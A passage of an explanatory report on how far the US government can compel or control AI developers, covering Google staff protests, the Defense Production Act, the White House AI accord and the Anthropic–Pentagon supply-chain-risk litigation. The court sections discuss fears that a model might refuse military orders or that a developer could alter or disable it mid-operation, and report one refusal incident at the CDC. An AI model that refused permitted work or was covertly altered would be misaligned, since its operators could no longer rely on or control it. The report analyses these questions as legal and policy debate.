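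The larger pool of suppliers weakens staff in another way. The Pentagon now has eight companies under contract for its classified networks, so employees at one of them cannot stop it from getting AI, and their managers know that a rival will take any contract they refuse. This was partly true in 2018, when Maven already had several subcontractors.

The biggest change may be in how the government treats a company that refuses. The Pentagon thanked Google and moved on in 2018, but in 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and tried to cut it off from other customers. A Google executive who could accept losing a few hundred engineers, or a $200 million contract, might still have been unwilling to risk that. If so, employees could have lost even with as much leverage as in 2018, because managers now had more to fear from the Pentagon. The protests alone are not enough to decide between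 this explanation and Nolan's, though the threat to Anthropic is better documented than any fall in the value of DeepMind's researchers.

### Did Google's work in China help the PLA?

Critics soon used Google's departure from Maven against the company. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking US officer, told a Senate committee that Google's work in China "indirectly" benefited the Chinese military. Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing a little over a year earlier. In July the investor Peter Thiel went further. He called Google's behaviour "seemingly treasonous" and asked the FBI and CIA to investigate whether Chinese intelligence had infiltrated the company.

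Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military but did work with the Pentagon, in areas such as cybersecurity and health care. Later in July, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said he and Trump had looked into the matter and found no cause for concern. Neither Dunford nor Thiel had published evidence that any particular technology had reached the PLA through Google. Thiel also had a financial interest, because he had co-founded Palantir, which competes for the kind of work Google had given up.

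Dunford's claim that Google indirectly helped the PLA is hard to refute, because Google publishes much of its research and Chinese engineers can read it whether or not Google has offices in China. By that standard, most American universities also help the PLA, as does Meta, because PLA-linked researchers used a model it published. Dunford had a better point about appearances, because a company that did AI research in Beijing while turning down an American drone project had to explain why the risk of military use mattered only for the drone project.

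### Do the protests do more harm than good?

Critics often complain that protest only moves the work to a less careful company. The 2018 protesters had already heard this, and Common Dreams (2018) quotes their reply that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make the project any less risky for Google. They also said they could not outsource moral responsibility to others. Their reply addresses what they themselves should do, but not whether protest makes anyone safer.

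Project Maven continued and grew after Google left, which supports the critics' practical argument. But they also need to show that the company that leaves would have been more careful than its replacement, and Google is a poor example because legal experts consider its 2026 contract the most permissive of those known. Protest also delays a project while the Pentagon finds and trains a new supplier, which helps people who oppose the project and hurts everyone else.

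The worry about China is that protests slow only the American side, since Chinese AI workers are not known to have protested against military work. Hassabis has defended Google's new policy by saying that the company needs to work with governments so that democratic values win. Turner replies that a developer can help a democracy compete without accepting every use its military wants, and he tried to show how in his proposal. It is doubtful that the Pentagon would have signed it, given how it treated Anthropic. There is little evidence that the protests have set the US military back. The military was using Maven's software against Islamic State before most Google employees knew about the project, and it kept using Claude through much of the war with Iran.

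Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run Maven, has questioned whether the Pentagon is testing AI less rigorously in its hurry to deploy it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. If he is right to worry, staff who ask for more oversight could be helping the military avoid serious mistakes.

Nadella's objection in 2019 was that in a democracy voters choose the government, the government decides what its armed forces need, and nobody elected a few thousand engineers to overrule it. The objection works best when one company has something the military cannot get elsewhere, because a refusal then decides policy. It is weaker when eight companies are willing to sell, because the government can still buy what one company's engineers decline to build.

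Asaro adds that Google is a global company, with personal data on billions of people, and asks whether it should use its technology to strengthen one country's military. Liguori, for example, is an Italian who worked at DeepMind in London. She had no say through American elections in what the Pentagon did with her work, so her only real choice was whether to keep doing it.

Some protests, such as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, address governments. This avoids the complaints about replacement suppliers and democracy, because a law would bind Google's competitors as well as Google, and elected representatives would have passed it. But employees have no special leverage over a legislature, which does not have to replace them when they quit. Turner, who calls Congress "a potted plant in the corner", still thinks Google should have lobbied it for legal safeguards after signing,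 because Google has far more influence there than its engineers do.

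## How far can the US government compel or take over an AI developer?

The US government can stop a developer from selling abroad, bar it from military work and require it to fill government orders first. No court has ruled on whether officials could legally make a developer remove a model's safeguards. Taking over a whole company would probably require a new law, except perhaps in a major war.

### From contract terms to emergency powers

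| Power | Legal basis and trigger | Main limit | Notable recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying terms | Procurement law, when a company wants a contract | The company can decline | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" order, January 2026 |
| Export licensing | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, when officials see a risk to security or foreign policy | Can block transfers to foreigners but cannot make anyone supply the government | The 18-day restriction on two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
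| Security clearances | The president's control of secrets, when staff need access to them | Affects only classified work | Suspensions at SentinelOne, April 2025 |
| Invention secrecy orders | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, when publishing a patent could harm national security | Covers only inventions in patent applications | About 6,000 orders in force in 2022 |
| Equity stakes | A spending law, when a company agrees to sell shares | The company can refuse | The Intel stake, August 2025 |
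| Defense Production Act | The 1950 act, when the president finds an order necessary for national defence | Unclear for products a company does not make | Munitions agreements, June 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers | A 1977 act, when the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Needs a foreign interest | Tariffs, which the Supreme Court struck down in early 2026 |

The government's buying terms can affect how a supplier runs its business. Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* reports that an executive order of January 2026 limits share buybacks and dividends at underperforming defence contractors, and that a Senate committee wants to make a stricter version a condition of working for the Pentagon. Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026) reported that the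 House Armed Services Committee voted in June to give the Pentagon broad default rights over software that contractors deliver. A contractor could limit those rights partly by showing that it had paid for the development itself, which a frontier developer could easily do.

Export licensing is a stronger tool because it can stop a product quickly, and Congress exempted it from much of the court review that other agencies' decisions face. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export. If the Commerce Department required licences for a model's weights, a developer might need permission before letting some of its foreign engineers handle them.

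Courts have traditionally deferred to the president on security clearances, but in 2025 judges struck down orders that withdrew them from several law firms. In April 2025 Trump suspended clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected his claims about the 2020 election. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its staff had clearances.

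A secrecy order bars an inventor from publishing or discussing an invention for a year at a time, and the inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher, and lifted it after he and his university protested. A developer can avoid this risk by not applying for a patent, and most frontier developers already keep their training methods secret.

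The government bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with grants it had already awarded the chipmaker. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It gained more control over US Steel in June 2025, when it demanded a golden share with vetoes over plant closures as a condition of approving a Japanese takeover. Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel wanted limits on the Pentagon's shareholdings and a board to oversee them.

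The government had leverage over Intel because the company needed money, and over US Steel's buyer because it needed permission for the purchase. It has less leverage over a leading AI developer that can raise money by selling shares. Anthropic's share sale in November raised about nine times what the government paid for its stake in Intel.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting officials command a company. Congress passed it for the Korean War, and later presidents stretched the meaning of national defence. Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have used the law to subsidise industries they favour. In October 2026 the Trump administration put money from the act into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to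 GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

The Defense Production Act's powers of compulsion matter more to AI developers than its subsidies. The most commonly used of these powers is the priority order. An agency gives its order a rating, and the supplier must generally fill that order before unrated work and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The top rating is DX, and the ordinary one is DO. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, so most are routine. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, applies the priority power to AI. The government would get the same Claude as everyone else, but would get it first. If Anthropic ran short of chips and had to make commercial customers wait, the act would protect it from their lawsuits.

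The allocation power goes further, letting the president direct materials, services and facilities to wherever national defence requires them. During the Korean War the government used it to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian production. Officials could presumably use it to reserve part of a data centre for military work. The president may not use it to control the general market for a material unless the material is scarce and essential, and the military could not otherwise get it without serious disruption. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, who notes that presidents have hardly used the power since the 1950s, so its limits are mostly untested.

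The act also lets officials demand information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used this power to make AI developers report on very large training runs, their safety tests and who held the model weights. Republicans called that overreach, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

**Is the act still in force?** The Defense Production Act remains in force under a stopgap law that runs out on 11 December 2026. The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. The annual defence act extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump then signed the stopgap law, which extends defence production authorities among others, as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reported.

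The House has voted to renew the act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*, but the annual defence bill was still unfinished in early December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House is preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March. By then Democrats will control both chambers and could add their own limits.

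The Congressional Research Service lists four sections of the Defense Production Act that never expire. One covers voluntary agreements between companies. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump used this section in June for munitions makers. A company that follows an approved agreement has a defence against antitrust claims, so the section might also let rival AI developers pool some of their work under government supervision, if they wanted to.

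### Could the act make a developer remove safeguards?

Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, but Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of the week in favour of the supply-chain-risk designation. So no court had to decide what the act allows.

An order for an existing model on its usual terms would be easy to defend. An order for the same model without the developer's usage policy would be more open to dispute. Officials could argue that they were only buying an existing product on different terms, since the weights would not change. The allocation power lets the president set whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The developer could answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells nobody a version without them. The regulations normally let a supplier turn away a buyer who rejects its regular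 terms, but the Commerce Department can override this.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government because Congress wrote the allocation power broadly.

Winning that argument might not get the Pentagon what it wanted, since a model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them under any contract. Removing the refusals takes further training, which looks more like making a new product, and lawyers disagree about whether the act covers that. The Department of Homeland Security has taken the view that it can make companies accept orders for things they do not normally produce. Baker replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. The Supreme Court has also become wary of presidents who find sweeping powers in vague laws, as it showed in the tariff case.

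The government can point to the act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. It also has a partial precedent from March 2020, when Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never done before. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with another company and did not challenge the order in court. An order to train a new model would depend even more on the broad reading of the act, and it would occupy a developer's chips for months.

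Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts to make Apple unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests in 2016. The government would have a better case against an AI developer, because the FBI had relied on an old law that fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly gives the president power to compel companies.

A developer could also argue that compulsion violates its free-speech rights, because training a model involves choosing what it will say and the First Amendment generally stops the government from making a company express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said the First Amendment protects some decisions about what an algorithm shows people, although several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument is probably stronger for a public chatbot than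 for a model that sorts intelligence on a classified network, because few people would mistake the intelligence model's output for the company's opinion.

Since wilful disobedience is a crime, a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order within days. Even if it lost, the government's order would bind only the company, so its engineers could resign. Those who stayed might do the work badly, and officials would struggle to prove this was deliberate. Baker thinks officials can sometimes get what they want just by having the law available, which may be why Hegseth made the threat.

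### Could the president seize a company?

In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled two months later, by six votes to three, that he could not do this without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman had not relied on that power, and Congress let it expire in 1953.

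The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president order military goods that Congress has authorised and take over a plant if its owner refuses to make them. The law covers "articles or materials", so the government would have to persuade a court that an AI model is one of these. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is less suited to controlling an AI developer. It lets the president freeze foreign property or block dealings with foreigners, but it gives him no clear control over an American company's work at home.

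The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, a third of the $1.15 trillion defence bill that the House passed in July. Anthropic's revenue has grown almost fivefold since February, so the price would presumably be much higher now.

### What the developers promised in September

Apart from its campaign against Anthropic, the Trump administration has mostly preferred requests to orders. In June Trump set up a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met the leading developers in August to clarify the rules but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers.

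On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour during training and use, and to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

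The accord's commitments are not legally enforceable. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore presumably choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a developer that advertised audits it had never held, but probably not against one that stopped holding audits and admitted it.

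The accord also puts no limits on the government. Its four commitments do not cover surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two uses over which Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed. The signers acknowledge that it might later make sense to turn the commitments into law, but Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

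On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. *The Task Force Is Real* (White Rabbit Report, 2026), a secondhand account of Politico's reporting, names Emil Michael of the Pentagon as one of the force's vice chairs. If that is right, Clayton and Michael will both shape AI policy while working for major customers of the developers.

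The clearest public follow-up has come from the Justice Department, which announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate the department's AI prosecutions and lawsuits and act as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force could make existing laws easier to use against a developer, but it does not give anyone the power to approve a model or stop its release. Congress would probably have to grant that power.

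### Should there be a single government project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some kind of general AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the developers might merge or work under government contract, much as Lockheed Martin does, with their core researchers at a secure site. He did not expect formal nationalisation. His main reasons for expecting a government project were that start-ups could not keep such technology from Chinese spies and that a weapon this powerful should be under a government's chain of command. No such project existed in early December 2026, although his deadline had not passed.

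In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its leading recommendation. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build general AI, defined as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment DX ratings, which could let the programme get chips before commercial buyers. Congress has not set up the programme. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with the same comparison to the Manhattan Project, but it applies AI to scientific research and leaves the developers independent.

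In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the think tank Convergence Analysis argued that officials would probably avoid a full takeover and gain control step by step, through measures such as security rules, oversight and contracts. The events of 2026 fit this prediction better than Aschenbrenner's. Officials have used export rules to delay a release and have put OpenAI's engineers inside military headquarters. But "nationalisation" still seems too strong a word, because the government does not decide what Anthropic or Google trains next.

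In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tentatively favored having several general AI projects in the West rather than one. They thought a single project would concentrate power much more and were unsure whether it would improve security or reduce racing overall.

Security is the most common argument for merging AI developers into one project. Spy agencies could help protect it, and a single site would have fewer entry points to guard than five companies. But a thief who got in would find everything in one place, and China would learn from an official crash programme what was worth stealing. The Manhattan Project had military guards and strict secrecy, but Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The government could also help the companies protect their model weights without merging them.

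If three equal developers merged, they could pool their chips and triple the size of a training run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, so tripling would equal roughly ten months of growth. The gain would come only once, and the project could lose much of it while the developers combined their code and staff. The merger would also remove the pressure to keep up with domestic rivals.

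The most serious objection to a takeover is that it concentrates power. A president in sole control of the best models could use them against political opponents, with no other developer able to check them or offer an alternative. Supporters can reply that a president at least faces elections and courts, whereas a chief executive answers to a board. That is a fair point about who should have the power, but keeping several developers under public rules would give any one person less of it.

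A single project would also lose staff. Some researchers would refuse to work for the military, as the resignations at Google suggest. Many others could not join, because a US security clearance normally requires citizenship and a large share of the leading researchers were born abroad. Pay is an easier problem. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract during the Second World War, and a modern project could likewise keep researchers employed by the developers at their current pay.

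## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon settle?

The dispute has not settled the main legal question, which is whether the government may declare a developer a security risk for refusing the military's terms. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under a different law, and that ruling keeps Claude out of military work for now.

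### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Judge Rita Lin recounted the negotiations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When Anthropic won its two-year contract in July 2025, the military was already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security problem, and after 18 months of vetting it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

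The limits became an issue in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael then exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March.

Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He defended the limit on weapons by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model could remove the objection about weapons, but the one about surveillance would remain until the law changed. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

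### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

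Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

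The formal justification came afterwards. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed determinations under two laws on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael nevertheless sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off its systems within 180 days.

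### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement on the evening of 27 February. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but said it had also secured limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

The part of the contract that OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from letting the model by itself direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's limit did not depend on those rules. OpenAI has argued that its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, but the published wording leaves this unclear.

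The two companies are closer on surveillance. The first version of OpenAI's agreement mostly required the Pentagon to follow existing law. The wording renegotiated in early March bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. Accidental collection, one of Amodei's worries, would probably not break that rule.

OpenAI also says it can partly enforce its limits through its own safeguards and cleared engineers. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon's promise. According to Lin's order, Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitoring could not stop the model from answering.

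In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". His company had just lost the work to OpenAI, so he was not neutral. Outsiders cannot check whether he is right without seeing the oversight section of OpenAI's contract, which is blacked out. The Pentagon probably found OpenAI's terms easier to accept because they mostly let the government decide what its own rules require.

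### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Section 3252 dates from 2010, and Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
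| What the law protects | The Pentagon's national-security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy, and the data on it |
| Where Anthropic sued | A federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September |

Anthropic filed two separate cases on 9 March because a supplier must bring a challenge under Section 4713 directly in the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the orders before her, including Trump's. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's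 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove this, a company must show that it spoke on a protected subject, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

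Officials themselves had supplied much of the evidence. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo listed the company's public statements among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin also relied on the timing. The orders came the day after Amodei's statement, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

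The timing is weaker evidence than the words. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the contract terms, so he may simply have been carrying out that threat. But Amodei had already criticised military and surveillance uses of AI in a January essay and a newspaper interview, and these may have provoked the threat.

The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked with the two limits for two years and was still negotiating after the ban. The ban also went far beyond any risk to weapons or intelligence systems. It covered agencies with no part in defence, and Hegseth's post covered private deals unconnected to the military. The government conceded that no statute authorised the post's ban on commercial activity.

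She also found that Section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic. In her reading, the law is aimed at hidden sabotage, and a company that states its terms openly does not become an adversary by being stubborn. Nothing in the record supported Michael's fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off. The company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the model does not change by itself.

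Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures he had considered. Anthropic had no chance to answer the case against it and saw the reasons only after it sued. Lin thought a warning could have prevented the mistake about access, because the company could have explained how its software works.

Anthropic won only in part. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

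### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The case depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, for the majority, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Under this reading, only what the supplier does to the product matters, whatever its motive.

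The majority also needed a reason to think such training could endanger military work. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" as expected. He relied on two incidents: Claude had refused to answer government researchers' questions, and Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation.

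Both incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the operation in a conversation with a military software vendor, but there is no record that the company tried to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. The operation may have been the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which, according to Adevărul, US forces used Claude.

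The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin's record shows that each update is a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Testing reduces the risk but cannot remove it, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter in a war.

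Section 4713 normally requires the government to warn a supplier and let it respond before excluding it. The Pentagon did not do this, but the majority called the omission harmless, according to Mondaq. The majority also found no due-process violation, because the Pentagon explained its decision promptly and let Anthropic contest it afterwards. Hegseth had declared the matter urgent, but he gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude. That is a long time to keep using software that might be sabotaged, although replacing it during a war takes time.

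The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but found no link between that speech and the exclusion. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

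The differences between the two laws explain only part of the conflict between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of Section 3252 or her view that Anthropic had no bad motive. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted and whether it had to give notice first, and neither question depends on the words "adversary" and "any person". Lin was judging a wider set of actions, including Trump's order, so it is possible that the broad ban was retaliation and the narrower exclusion was not. However, the same memo supported both of Hegseth's determinations, which makes it difficult to attribute separate motives to them.

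### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Section 4713 requires malicious intent, as Section 3252 does. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being designated a national-security threat.

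Her disagreement did not follow party lines, since Republican presidents appointed all three judges (Ars Technica, *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech*, April 2026). Trump appointed two of them, Katsas and Rao.

The wording of the law partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before one verb but not before "manipulate", which helps the majority. Henderson can reply that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often interpret a general word by the specific words around it.

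Her reading also avoids the strange result that every frontier developer, including OpenAI, manipulates its product. Under the majority's definition they all do, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Under that definition, the law would give little protection to a supplier the defence secretary has come to distrust, because a court would ask only whether his fear was reasonable.

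### Can a military rely on a supplier with limits?

The Pentagon's case is strongest in an emergency. If a commander is using Claude to help stop a missile attack, a refusal could kill people before anyone has time to call the company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and had filed a brief for the Pentagon.

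Michael has given one example that supports the argument. He says that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to phone them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. No armed force could accept that in combat. But his claim comes from a declaration he wrote after the lawsuit began. It also concerns only exceptions to the two limits, so most military work would have needed no phone call.

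Anthropic could not have stopped the Pentagon from breaking the company's limits on Claude's use. The more realistic danger was that Claude would refuse an order because of its training. No public evidence shows that Claude Gov ever refused an order during an operation. The government did not dispute evidence that Anthropic's government customers had given it only positive feedback outside the negotiations.

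The government's behaviour after the ban is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding software flaws, and the White House discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around then.

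Continued use is weaker evidence against the narrower argument that Katsas accepted. An agency can reasonably let a model search for software flaws, where engineers check the results, but not want it in a weapon. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The Pentagon could also have solved the problem by cancelling the contract, especially since Amodei had offered to help. It replied that cancelling would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. That is the best reason for going beyond cancellation, but Lin noted that Michael never mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

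In November Michael gave CNBC a broader reason for the exclusion, saying that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Lin's account of the final negotiations includes only the two limits, so Michael may have been describing Anthropic's older or standard terms.

### Can a supplier refuse without being called a danger?

Anthropic argues that a company may refuse a customer's terms, even the military's, and should lose only that customer. It had stated its limits openly and offered a smooth handover. A company planning sabotage would presumably have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet.

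The weakness in this argument is that Anthropic wanted to stay in the military's supply chain and keep its limits rather than leave, which could cause problems that its departure would not. The Pentagon could reasonably decide to exclude models with such limits from all its work, including work done by contractors.

The government could have excluded Anthropic from defence work without labelling it an adversary. The label worried other businesses in a way that an ordinary cancellation would not have. In the weeks before Lin blocked the government's orders, more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about them, and many were worried about being associated with the company. Trade groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

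Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did the former defence secretary Leon Panetta. Rozenshtein, who leaned slightly towards the government on the Defense Production Act, also filed one for Anthropic. Thayer's was the only outside brief for the Pentagon. The imbalance suggests that some people who used to run the armed forces dispute the Pentagon's position, but it does not show that Anthropic was right on the law.

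### What contractors may still do with Claude

The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's original order. A contractor may not use Claude to perform a defence contract that contains the exclusion, but it can usually keep using Claude elsewhere. A shipbuilder could use Claude for its payroll but not to design submarines for the Navy. It would need to be able to prove that it keeps the two separate, because the rules require a reasonable inquiry before it certifies compliance.

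The exclusion does not automatically bind every contractor. Mondaq advises that a company has no duty to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. Steptoe considers a formal order on the government's contracting website necessary for applying the exclusion broadly, and the Pentagon had not posted one by mid-October. The Pentagon has also suggested that Claude is barred from certain contractor systems even for other work, a restriction that may exceed its powers.

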